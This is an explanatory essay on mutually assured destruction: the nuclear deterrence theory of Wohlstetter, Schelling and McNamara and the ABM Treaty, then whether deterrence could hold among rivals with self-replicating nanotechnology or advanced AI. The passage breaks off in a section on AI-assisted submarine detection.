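# Mutually assured destruction as a model for advanced AI and nanotechnology, and the case against it

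## What does mutually assured destruction need in order to work?

Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is a condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by attacking. The term comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Since the 1980s, writers on technology have asked whether a similar balance could keep the peace among actors armed with self-replicating nanotechnology, or with artificial intelligence far more capable than people, and many have concluded that it could not. Their case depends on what maintained the nuclear balance, which was less the size of the arsenals than the near certainty that part of each would survive an attack.

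### From vulnerable bombers to assured destruction

The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Within a few years both countries had hydrogen bombs, which were about a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb, according to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera in *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics*. Many commentators thought this made a major war all but impossible. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer compared the two countries to scorpions in a bottle.

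Albert Wohlstetter rejected that conclusion in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and he objected to judging deterrence by counting weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles would still be mad to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter answered that the ten bombs would almost certainly never arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, he put the chance of any of them surviving at about one in a million. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, which means having forces that can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage.

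He broke that capability into six hurdles. A retaliatory force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters or evacuation. Failure at any one hurdle means the force fails altogether, so the chances of clearing each one multiply. A weapon with a four-in-five chance at each of the last five hurdles would destroy its target only about one time in three.

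Weapons that cleared one hurdle easily often had trouble with another. Polaris submarines could hide, but an enemy might jam their communications or destroy the centres that gave them orders. Their missiles were also small and inaccurate. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the population of a city of 900,000 without shelters. It would take about 60 if the city had good blast shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters.

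Over the following decade the United States removed much of this danger by putting missiles underground and on submarines. Robert McNamara (1967), then Secretary of Defense, counted 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 41 Polaris submarines with 656 launchers, most of them hidden at sea, and about 600 long-range bombers in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech. He defined "assured destruction" as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage even after a surprise first strike. He said the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, if delivered, would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

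The Soviet Union took longer to build a force that could survive a first strike. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara estimated that it had between 310 and 364 launchers for intercontinental missiles in 1966, more than 140 of them in unprotected sites. He expected it to have at least 630 hardened launchers by 1971. Destruction was mutual by then, since he estimated that 28 percent of Americans would die even if the United States struck first.

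Neither government had wanted it so. Each would have preferred to strip the other of its power to retaliate, Van Evera writes, and neither could escape the technology. Even the name came from an opponent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute put "mutual" in front of McNamara's phrase in a 1969 newspaper article, for the sake of the acronym. (Some accounts date the coinage to 1962.)

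Van Evera and Wohlstetter disagree on how hard it is to protect nuclear weapons from attack. Van Evera argues that they are so light, cheap and easy to hide that protecting them costs far less than destroying them. Wohlstetter calculated that a missile costing sixteen million dollars could destroy a squadron of heavy bombers costing perhaps half a billion over five years. Both can be right because they had different weapons in mind, and a submarine in mid-ocean is much harder to target than a bomber on a known airfield. Survivability therefore depends on the weapon, how it is based and the date, since later technology can make a once-survivable weapon vulnerable.

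### When striking first looks like the better choice

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines how two sides that both prefer peace can still find reasons to attack. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad if the burglar left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

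A small example with invented numbers shows what surviving forces do to this fear. The entries are the payoffs to one side.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Strike, where a first strike disarms the rival | −10 | −60 |
| Strike, where retaliation is assured | −100 | −100 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will strike. Waiting is worth −100*p* on average. If a first strike would disarm the rival, striking is worth −10(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or −10 − 50*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.2, so a government that puts the chance of being attacked above 20 percent does better by attacking, even though it would much prefer peace. If retaliation is assured, striking is worth −100 whatever the rival does, so waiting is better at any probability below 1.

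Daniel Ellsberg (1960) named this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. Schelling finds it by dividing the loss from attacking needlessly by the loss from wrongly holding back, which gives the odds of attack at which a side should strike. Here the losses are 10 and 40, so the odds are one to four, a probability of 20 percent. The threshold varies between the two extremes. For example, if some of the rival's weapons survive, so that a side loses 50 by striking alone and 80 when both sides strike, the critical risk is about 71 percent.

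Ellsberg advised raising the rival's critical risk by making one's own weapons harder to destroy without making them much better at striking first. He thought a plan to put exposed medium-range missiles in Europe would do the reverse. The missiles would add little to American retaliation, since a surprise attack would destroy most of them, but they would make an American first strike more damaging. The Soviet Union would therefore have more reason to fear such a strike and to attack before it came.

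In Schelling's model, mutual fear either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain, with no gradual rise in between. Each side has a fixed chance of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality, and both sides know both figures. Schelling chose payoffs that lead a player to attack first if the chance of being attacked is above 50 percent. When each side had a 20 percent chance, both held back, and their fear of each other added no danger beyond the original 20 percent. When one side had an 80 percent chance and the other 20, the steadier player attacked in self-defence, and the erratic one, foreseeing this, attacked as well.

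A gradual spiral appeared only when Schelling stopped assuming that each side calculates and instead let nervousness directly raise the odds of shooting. Real leaders presumably both calculate and act on nerves. Either way, a government benefits when its enemy feels secure. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

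### Six conditions

Mutually assured destruction seems to need six things to remain stable: retaliation that survives attack, no gain from arming or striking early, knowledge of the rival's forces, attribution of attacks, few actors, and decision-makers who value survival. Van Evera also lists six attributes that make nuclear actors deterrable. His list overlaps with this one but gives more attention to how accurately leaders perceive their neighbours and whether they place too much value on conquest.

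Each side first needs a force that can survive an attack and retaliate, since without one it cannot deter the other. The number of weapons counts only after subtracting expected losses. Schelling argued that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which a tenth would survive. McNamara added that the rival must also believe that the country has both the force and the will to use it.

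Mutually assured destruction requires that neither side gain by acting early, and this requirement has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side gains an advantage by striking first when war seems near. It removes the motive for a pre-emptive attack, which a side makes because it believes the other is about to strike. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains an advantage by suddenly building more or better weapons than its rival. Without it, a side that expects to fall behind may consider a preventive attack, striking now because its rival will be stronger later. Christopher Chyba's *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020) treats the two together and warns that a single new technology can help crisis stability and harm arms-race stability.

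Counterintuitively, large arsenals can help with both. Schelling imagined a defender that needs 100 missiles left over for an adequate reply, and an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs about 200. If the defender has 400, the attacker must destroy 300 of them, which takes two shots at each of the 400, or about 800 missiles. If the defender has 800, the attacker needs about 2,400. Each time the defender doubles its force, the attacker must therefore much more than double its own, and it gains little from a modest secret build-up. Van Evera describes arsenals this large as being on "the flat of the curve", where extra weapons hardly change what either side would suffer.

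Schelling warned that this calculation was too simple to justify arms races, and later changes in weapons proved him right. The calculation assumes that one attacking missile can destroy at most one defending missile. In the 1970s, both superpowers put several independently aimed warheads on single missiles. Chyba explains that a missile of this kind in a vulnerable silo is a tempting target, because an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy many.

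Knowledge of the rival's forces matters because governments also plan for forces they cannot see. McNamara said that security meant assuming "a worst plausible case". Schelling concluded from President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection that a state not planning a surprise attack should want its enemy to be able to see that it isn't planning one. Chyba observes that other powers can watch the tests a missile defence has to go through, whereas a government's advances in cyber weapons or AI may stay hidden until it uses them, and perhaps afterwards.

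A threat of retaliation also requires that the victim can identify the attacker and has something to strike. Tracking systems can usually trace a missile to its launch point, but biological attacks and cyberattacks can be very hard to trace, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear. Van Evera adds that a terrorist group may have no territory to threaten even when its victims know who it is.

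Mutually assured destruction needs few actors because each pair of states is a relationship that can go wrong. Two states make one pair, while the nine that have nuclear weapons today make 36. With more states, each also has to consider several enemies acting together, which is why McNamara wanted a force sufficient against any "combination of aggressors". Newcomers may also be too poor to build forces that can survive an attack. Van Evera asks his students, without giving an answer, whether five to ten nuclear powers might be the most peaceful arrangement.

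Last, the people who decide have to care about what retaliation would destroy. Wohlstetter doubted that one could assume this even of ordinary governments. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. A leadership that expected fewer deaths than that from a nuclear war, and feared revolt or defeat if it held back, might see a first strike as the smaller risk. The threat of retaliation does not deter a leader who does not mind the losses, or who values destroying others above saving his own people.

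### Why the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed

The theory implies that governments wishing to avoid war should leave their own cities open to missiles, which many people found perverse. Defending the retaliatory weapons is harmless, since it secures the second strike. But Van Evera describes a nationwide missile defence, which would also protect cities, as half of a first-strike system, because an attacker could destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and then shoot down the few launched in reply. In the table above, a good enough defence moves a state from the bottom row to the one above it.

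McNamara also thought that city defences would fail because the Soviet Union could offset them at about the same cost, leaving both sides about as exposed as before. His memorandum examined two packages of missile defences, bomber defences and shelters. The lighter one would defend 25 cities against missiles and add about $10.3 billion in development and investment, but the Soviet Union could restore its power to retaliate with 200 mobile missiles, at about $10 billion over ten years. The heavier one would cover 52 cities and add $19.8 billion, and the Soviet Union could offset it with 650 missiles for roughly $20 billion.

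At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. McNamara made the same case in public that September, arguing that a heavy American system would push the Soviet Union to add enough missiles to cancel it. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). In the same speech, he announced that the United States would deploy a light system.

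On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty). They reasoned in its preamble that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely. The treaty allowed each side missile defences in only two areas, one of them protecting the national command, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the agreement. A companion accord capped offensive missiles. Each population remained, in effect, a hostage for its government's good behaviour, as in Schelling's earlier description of the balance of terror.

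The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew, after giving six months' notice on 13 December 2001 (Wikipedia, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty with helping to make later cuts in both arsenals possible. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not feel threatened, as one would expect of a country with far more warheads than any planned defence could stop. The old worry still applies to small arsenals. Chyba gives the example of China, which might think American defences could catch the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

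### What the nuclear record can show

The best evidence for the theory of mutually assured destruction is that, as it predicts, no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. But on at least two occasions, something other than fear of retaliation prevented a nuclear launch.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some later accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

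These episodes fall under Wohlstetter's hurdles of peacetime operation and command. A threat of retaliation deters people who are weighing an attack, but it does much less to guard against a faulty sensor or a captain who believes the war has already begun. Secure forces would have done little in the case of the submarine, but they do help with the faulty sensor because, as Schelling pointed out, a state that can absorb a strike has less need to act quickly on an alarm that may be mistaken.

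The evidence also comes from only one history. The Soviet test of 1949 was 77 years ago. If the chance of nuclear war had been one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been about 93 percent. At one in a hundred it would have been 46 percent, and at three in a hundred nearly 10 percent. The peace is therefore evidence against very high annual risks, but it is too short to show whether the system fails once in a millennium or once in a century. MAD in the full sense has lasted for even less time, since in 1962 the United States had a large lead and many Soviet weapons were exposed to attack. It is also unclear from the record how much of the peace was due to deterrence rather than cautious leaders or luck.

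### The two technologies

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things with programmable molecular machines, including machines that can copy themselves. In the usual proposal, a device called an assembler would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where its program directs. It could build objects this way, including more assemblers. The idea is of military interest because of this copying. If an assembler took an hour to make another, and each copy did the same, one machine would become about a billion in thirty hours. Chemists have made molecular motors and folded DNA into designed shapes, and microscopes can push single atoms around a surface, but no one has built a self-replicating assembler. Whether one is possible is disputed, and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2003 that the chemistry would not allow it.

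Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons design, intelligence analysis, hacking and AI research. Many writers expect AI research to matter most, because systems that could build their own successors might turn a small lead into a large one. As of October 2026, nobody has shown that a superintelligent system exists, and nobody has built a molecular manufacturing machine. But AI is progressing fast, unlike molecular manufacturing. Companies improve their models every few months, and the leading ones now write working software, carry out long tasks on a computer and prove new mathematical results. Most of this was beyond the models of 2023.

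The argument over deterrence began with nanotechnology, the more distant of the two technologies. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that the first power to build assemblers could quickly arm itself beyond anyone's ability to resist. In 1997, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that molecular manufacturing would undermine nuclear deterrence and reward haste. In 2005, Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology doubted that MAD would carry over to nanotechnology. By contrast, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them.

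## Would nanotechnology reward the side that arms or strikes first?

Mark Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper he wrote at the University of Maryland, that nanotechnology would reward the side that armed or struck first. He thought rivals with self-copying factories would fail both Cold War tests of stability, arms-race stability and crisis stability. A government that began its build-up late would be badly outnumbered within hours. Once both sides had armed, whichever attacked first could destroy much of the other's force before it reacted. The factories would also make shelters, interceptors and tiny sabotage devices, weakening the threat of nuclear retaliation that had kept both sides cautious.

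Gubrud was impatient with military planners who imagined that only one side would have powerful new weapons, so he focused on rivals with about equal technology and resources.

### Arming first

Gubrud supposed that a mature replicator might need about fifteen minutes to copy itself. Within hours, such machines could multiply until they ran short of materials or energy. They would then build specialised machinery, which would build weapons. Each stage would take minutes to hours, and the whole build-up might take as little as a day. He expected early replicators to be slower and to need vats of fluid, special feedstocks and more energy.

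Suppose two rivals have the same starting stock and the same doubling time *T*, but one starts later by a delay *d*. While both are growing, the early side has 2^(*d*/*T*) times as much as the late one. Each doubling that the late side misses halves its relative strength, which is the "two-to-one" loss in Gubrud's paper. If the doubling time is fifteen minutes, an hour's delay is four missed doublings and leaves the late side outnumbered 16 to 1, while a two-hour delay leaves it outnumbered 256 to 1. In an ordinary arms race, if two countries each build 100 tanks a month and one starts a month late, it stays 100 tanks behind, and this gap matters less as both forces grow.

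The advantage is temporary, because the growth has to stop. Going from one kilogram to a billion tonnes takes about 40 doublings, or ten hours. If the leader runs out of matter or energy at that point, a rival that started an hour late reaches the same size an hour afterwards. The ratio also means little at the beginning, because sixteen kilograms of machinery isn't enough to conquer a country. If a force becomes dangerous at a million tonnes, the leader gets there after seven and a half hours and has three and a half hours to use its lead before the rival catches up. Gubrud worried about this kind of pressure. He thought a side with slightly inferior resources might start early and in secret, and then feel compelled to attack once its rival found out.

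The danger of a delay depends on the doubling time. In this table, each side starts with one kilogram and stops growing at a billion tonnes. The ratios show how far behind the late side is when it begins.

| Doubling time | One hour late | One day late | 30 days late | Time to a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 to 1 | Leader has finished | Leader has finished | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 1.03 to 1 | 2 to 1 | About a billion to 1 | 40 days |
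| 1 week | 1.004 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | About 20 to 1 | 40 weeks |
| 1 year | Almost equal | 1.002 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 40 years |

The delay runs from when the attacker starts until the victim's own factories begin copying themselves, so it includes noticing the build-up, believing the evidence and deciding what to do. If the attacker needs to outnumber the victim by *R* to 1, the victim is safe as long as its delay is shorter than *T* × log₂*R*. Gubrud thought a few-to-one imbalance might be enough. At four to one, the victim has two doublings to respond. That is half an hour at Gubrud's speed, two weeks if factories double weekly, and two years if they double annually.

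Governments have rarely responded to a threat within half an hour. American aircraft photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. President Kennedy saw the evidence on the 16th and announced his response on the 22nd. An eight-day delay would have left the United States about 1.5 percent behind a rival whose factories doubled every year, and outnumbered by slightly more than two to one if they doubled every week. If they doubled every fifteen minutes, the race would have ended more than a week before Kennedy spoke. Gubrud's conclusion about arms races is therefore right for very fast replicators and wrong for slow ones. The boundary depends on how quickly a government can detect a build-up and answer it. Agreed inspections would help by shortening the delay.

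A better design gives a different sort of lead. Suppose one side's machines copy themselves in 14 minutes and the other's in 15, and both sides start together. When the faster side has a billion tonnes of machines, it has about six times as much as the slower side. The ratio would be the same with doubling times of 14 and 15 days, but the slower side would then have about eighteen months to copy the better machine. Gubrud considered exactly matched technologies unrealistic, so some imbalance seems likely even between rivals that start together.

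Gubrud thought several industrial powers would probably reach the technology at about the same time, because even a few years' lead would be very expensive and countries unable to afford a crash programme might not be far behind. But he also thought the fear of a large lead would be enough to start a race. He expected trade to do less to hold rivals back, since it would shrink as countries made what they needed from local materials. Mike Treder similarly argued in IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* that countries that can supply themselves have less reason to stay on good terms.

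### Ambush at sea and in orbit

Crisis stability fails in Gubrud's account because the opposing forces would occupy the same places. Nobody owns the high seas or near-Earth orbit, and each side would fill them with small sensors and weapons. As their numbers grew, every machine would have an enemy close by. An attacker could send an encrypted order shortly in advance so that all its weapons fired at the same instant. The victim might have programmed its machines to hit back automatically, but no alarm can travel faster than light, and relaying it takes more time.

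Crowding matters because it shortens the time available to respond. A projectile moving at one kilometre per second takes one second to reach an enemy a kilometre away. In that second, an automated defender can detect the shot, send an alarm to the other side of the world and return fire. If the enemy is one metre away, the projectile arrives in a thousandth of a second, and the alarm can travel at most 300 kilometres in that time. As with the build-up, the danger depends on how long the attack takes compared with the response.

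The attacker's gain is less clear. Fast replication also helps the victim if its factories at home survive and still have materials and energy. An ambush that destroyed fifteen-sixteenths of the victim's forces would set it back by four doublings, or one hour at Gubrud's speed. The attacker would outnumber the victim 16 to 1 for a short time, as if it had started an hour early. To win for good, it would have to destroy the factories, which means attacking the victim's homeland and risking nuclear retaliation.

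Gubrud wrote that nuclear weapons "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent" to such an attack, but he doubted that commanders would stay calm with so much of their force exposed. A commander might reason that a war could be confined to the oceans and orbit, with mutual fear protecting the cities. Land borders would be somewhat safer than these shared spaces, because the two sides' weapons could not keep moving closer together. But a country facing masses of very fast missiles at its border might still lose a great deal in the first minutes.

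Gubrud granted that settlements far out in space could eventually put some forces beyond the reach of any plausible first strike. But he expected this to come too late, since the first settlements would probably belong to individual nations and would extend the confrontation into orbit. In the nearer term, he wanted to keep the forces apart by treaty, with a worldwide ban on placing or testing weapons in orbit and an agreed division of sea and space resources before anyone had the machines to seize them.

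### Wearing down the nuclear deterrent

In Gubrud's account, nanotechnology would make most of Wohlstetter's hurdles harder for a retaliatory force to clear.

Gubrud thought it would become impossible to hide anything as large as a Trident submarine in waters full of tiny sensors. The arithmetic supports him, assuming factories could make enough of them. A billion tonnes of machines weighing 25 grams each, spread evenly through the world's oceans, would put one about every 32 metres. A million tonnes would put one about every 320 metres, and a Trident submarine is about 170 metres long. But the sensors would also need power for months at a time and a way to report detections to someone who could act on them. Seawater blocks most radio waves, and Gubrud did not explain how the sensors would report. AI combined with ordinary sensors might threaten submarines sooner than nanotechnology would.

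Land-based missiles would be vulnerable to sabotage by machines the size of small insects. These might slip into a country over months, then swarm onto its weapons at a set time or quietly disable them at critical points. Gubrud thought they would blur the line between peace and war. Governments have usually tolerated spying in peacetime, but a government that found such machines in its missile silos might get no further warning before it lost the ability to retaliate. It would have a strong reason to launch while it could, even if the machines were only there to spy.

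Any missiles that were launched would meet almost unlimited numbers of small interceptors. Defences against nuclear missiles have always needed to be nearly perfect, since one warhead can destroy a city, and an attacker can set warheads to explode on interception and blast a way through. Gubrud accepted both points but thought that enough interceptors of different kinds would still wear down a limited attack. Shelters would reduce the damage from warheads that got through. Assembler-built machinery could dig deep tunnels for a whole population, with recycled air and water and shock absorbers in the walls. He estimated that building them might take days.

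None of these measures has to be perfect, because the chances multiply. Suppose each of 2,000 warheads must clear four hurdles, with an 80% chance of clearing each one. About 820 would destroy their targets. If nanotechnology reduced each chance to 50%, about 125 would. That would still be a catastrophe for most countries, but it is well below the 400 delivered weapons that McNamara used as his measure, and good shelters would reduce the deaths further, so some government might start to think it could win.

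The other side could answer by building more warheads. In this example it would need about 13,000 to get back to 820. Gubrud thought that, using conventional technology, China or India could have tens of thousands within about a decade, and the United States hundreds of thousands. With nanotechnology the totals might run into millions. He also expected radiation to be especially damaging to nanomachines, so some states might build weapons designed to make whole regions poisonous to them and to everything living there. He thought nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very advanced, and he doubted that politicians would dare attack a large arsenal even then.

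This is a substantial concession, and it makes the outcome depend on speed again. A decade is long enough to enlarge an arsenal if the rival's shelters and interceptors also take years to build. If they take days, the extra warheads must already exist. A government that took Gubrud seriously would therefore enlarge its arsenal before anyone had an assembler.

### Drexler's active shields

Eric Drexler had considered the same dangers a decade earlier, in chapters 11 and 12 of *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "active shields", automated defences made of small machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. A shield has to be in place before the hostile machines start to multiply, because a defence that starts late falls further behind with every doubling, just as an army does. Drexler therefore hoped that cooperating democracies would develop the technology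 first and use their lead to build the shields. He later wrote, in a debate with the chemist Richard Smalley that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

Rivals would have good reasons to fear such a shield. A shield that stopped only replicators would leave nuclear retaliation intact, but a system that can swarm over small machines can probably be made to swarm over missiles too. A state that could stop missiles would have half of a first-strike force, as Van Evera said of nationwide missile defence. The shield would also have to reach everywhere, since somebody could start a replicator anywhere. That would mean putting millions of tiny foreign machines on a rival's territory, where they would look very much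 like Gubrud's saboteurs.

The period before the shield is finished may be the most dangerous. A state that expects to be at the leader's mercy in a year has a motive to launch a preventive attack now. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, raises this as an objection to any sudden move towards a single world power. States with good reason to fear a takeover might strike first, and several already have nuclear weapons.

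The Foresight Institute instead proposes spreading control of the shield among many parties, so that nobody would need to trust a single controller. Each party would monitor the others, and if one went rogue, the rest would have to gather enough force to stop it. But they would have to agree that it had gone rogue before it outgrew them, and with fast replicators they might have less than an hour. They would also have to monitor chemistry at the molecular scale. This would be harder than monitoring uranium, which few people have private reasons to handle, because a great many people would own general-purpose molecular tools.

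A shield fast enough to work might have to act without waiting for a human decision. A 2004 essay on the website Nanotechnology Now objects to automating nuclear launches in this way. If delay is fatal, there is no time to check an alarm, and letting a computer both check the alarm and launch means accepting its errors. Even the few minutes Stanislav Petrov needed to recognise his false alarm might be too long.

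Shared development would give rivals less to fear than a shield built by one bloc alone, provided the sharing began before anyone had a lead to protect. In another article on Nanotechnology Now, Vandermolen wanted the United States to begin organising international regulation before the technology arrived, partly because nobody could say when that would be. Gubrud also thought governments would agree on controls far more easily in peacetime than during a race.

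### Are fast replicators possible?

All of this assumes that somebody can build the machines, which Smalley thought was impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. In the letters that Baum introduced, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole reactive molecules in position and let ordinary chemistry do the rest, as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells.

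Smalley argued that the comparison with enzymes counted against Drexler, because enzymes work in water and chemistry in water cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. A machine that worked without water, he wrote, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler answered that he meant something closer to a factory, with computers, conveyors and positioning devices but no enzymes. He said that holding molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules would never come into contact. In his last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably this way to be "a very, very short list".

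The New Atlantis (2004) concluded soon afterwards that no one had managed to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's proposal. That may be fair, but a design can survive criticism and still fail when somebody tries to build it. Answering Smalley's question about the list of reactions requires laboratory experiments.

Two papers from 2026 report work on mechanosynthesis, which means bringing molecules together in a chosen position and orientation so that they bond where the chemist wants. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a form of scanning tunnelling microscope to build small carbon structures on silicon, as described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes molecular tools that can both add atoms to a silicon surface and remove them. The tools produced previously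 unreported arrangements of carbon and silicon even with the simplest motion, which is to aim the tool and then move it straight up and down.

So Smalley's list has entries, but it is still short. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* uses a pair of carbon atoms as its building block and leaves other blocks and more complicated motions to future work. Cowie and colleagues still call complete control over the placing and bonding of atoms "a central challenge". A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single tool placing one pair every second would need nearly 800 million billion years to assemble it. Useful production therefore requires enormous numbers of tools working together, and neither paper describes a machine that makes more tools.

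More general assessments are also cautious. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, does not count nanotubes, folded DNA or scanning microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, since none of them allows programmable production of large objects. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Kosal writes that the new class of weapons that enthusiasts expected "remains to be realized". Even *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), a sympathetic article in Works in Progress, allows for hidden limits. Living cells prove that molecular machinery can work, just as birds proved that flight was possible, but engineers still had to build aeroplanes on different principles.

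Drexler's desktop factory contains no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", which removes the basis for one popular fear but not for Gubrud's. Drexler expected these factories to make more of themselves, so their number would grow exponentially even if nothing escaped. The important unknown is how long each factory would take to copy itself.

Some bacteria divide in less than fifteen minutes when they have plenty of food, so doubling that fast is possible on a small scale. On the scale of an arsenal, energy becomes a problem. Suppose that assembling a kilogram takes one megajoule, about a fiftieth of the electricity needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. Doubling from half a billion tonnes to a billion in fifteen minutes would then take about 560 terawatts, and the whole world uses about 20. A country with half a terawatt, roughly the electricity output of the United States, could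 double its stock every fifteen minutes only until it had about 450,000 tonnes. After that, growth would be linear, at 1.8 million tonnes an hour, and a rival that had started an hour late would be only about 4 percent behind a day later.

The machines could build their own power supply, but that takes time too. A commenter on *The industrial explosion*, an essay about industry run by AI, objects that solar power sets a longer minimum doubling time than the essay allows. A solar collector must gather as much energy as it took to make before it can power a copy of itself. Suppose making it takes one megajoule per kilogram, and each square metre, with its share of the machinery, weighs one kilogram and yields 40 watts on average. Gathering that energy would then take about seven hours. A collector ten times lighter would need only about 40 minutes, but a billion tonnes of it would cover the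 United States. Heat is also a problem, because a megajoule released inside a kilogram of rock would warm it by about a thousand degrees if none of the heat escaped.

A doubling time of fifteen minutes therefore looks too short for anything as large as an arsenal, unless the machines have a far more concentrated energy source than sunlight. Doubling times of hours or days are harder to rule out. If arsenals doubled every seven hours, an hour's delay would leave a government's arsenal about 10 percent smaller than its rival's, and a day's delay would leave it outnumbered eleven to one. Even if Gubrud overestimated the speed by a factor of nearly thirty, his argument could still hold for governments that take eight days to respond.

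Estimated doubling times for more familiar machinery are much longer. *The industrial explosion* reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and tentatively estimates that this would fall to around a year if AI supplied all the thinking and physical technology did not improve. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, a physicist gives a similar figure, which he calculated from tables of what each industry buys from the others. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. They place atomically precise manufacturing last, after a stage in which AI directs human workers and one in which robots build robots.

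Gubrud had anticipated that his argument might not need assemblers. He wrote that any fully automated production system can in principle copy itself, though one made of ordinary factories would take much longer. If such factories doubled every year, one side would need two years to build a four-to-one lead, and its rival would have that long to notice the construction and respond.

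## Could advanced AI destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate?

An attacker with advanced AI might not need new weapons to disarm a nuclear rival. The United States and Russia already have enough warheads to destroy most targets whose positions they know. Missiles on submarines and trucks stay safe mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are. Gubrud expected swarms of tiny machines to make these missiles impossible to hide. AI might make them harder to hide using sensors that already exist, because much of the work of finding them is picking faint signals out of large amounts of data.

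In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the word "superweapon" for a breakthrough that gives one state a decisive advantage. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", where the leading state must still fear nuclear retaliation, from a "strategic monopoly", where it no longer has to. Their possible routes to a monopoly include detecting submarines anywhere in the ocean, locating every mobile launcher, and building a missile defence that stops any retaliatory strike. They give little engineering detail for these. They also expect superintelligence to speed up all military research, so the decisive weapon might be one nobody has imagined yet.

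Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI would end mutually assured destruction. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a version of their article for Foreign Affairs, they accept that AI would help an attacker with every part of destroying a rival's ability to retaliate. They add that an attacker could also disable the networks that carry launch orders. But they think an attacker would need to be nearly certain that every part of the attack would succeed at once, and that rivals would keep changing their forces to prevent that certainty.

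### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies hunt submarines mostly by listening, but the newest submarines are quieter than much of the ocean around them. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. American submarines can also spread out over tens of millions of square kilometres.

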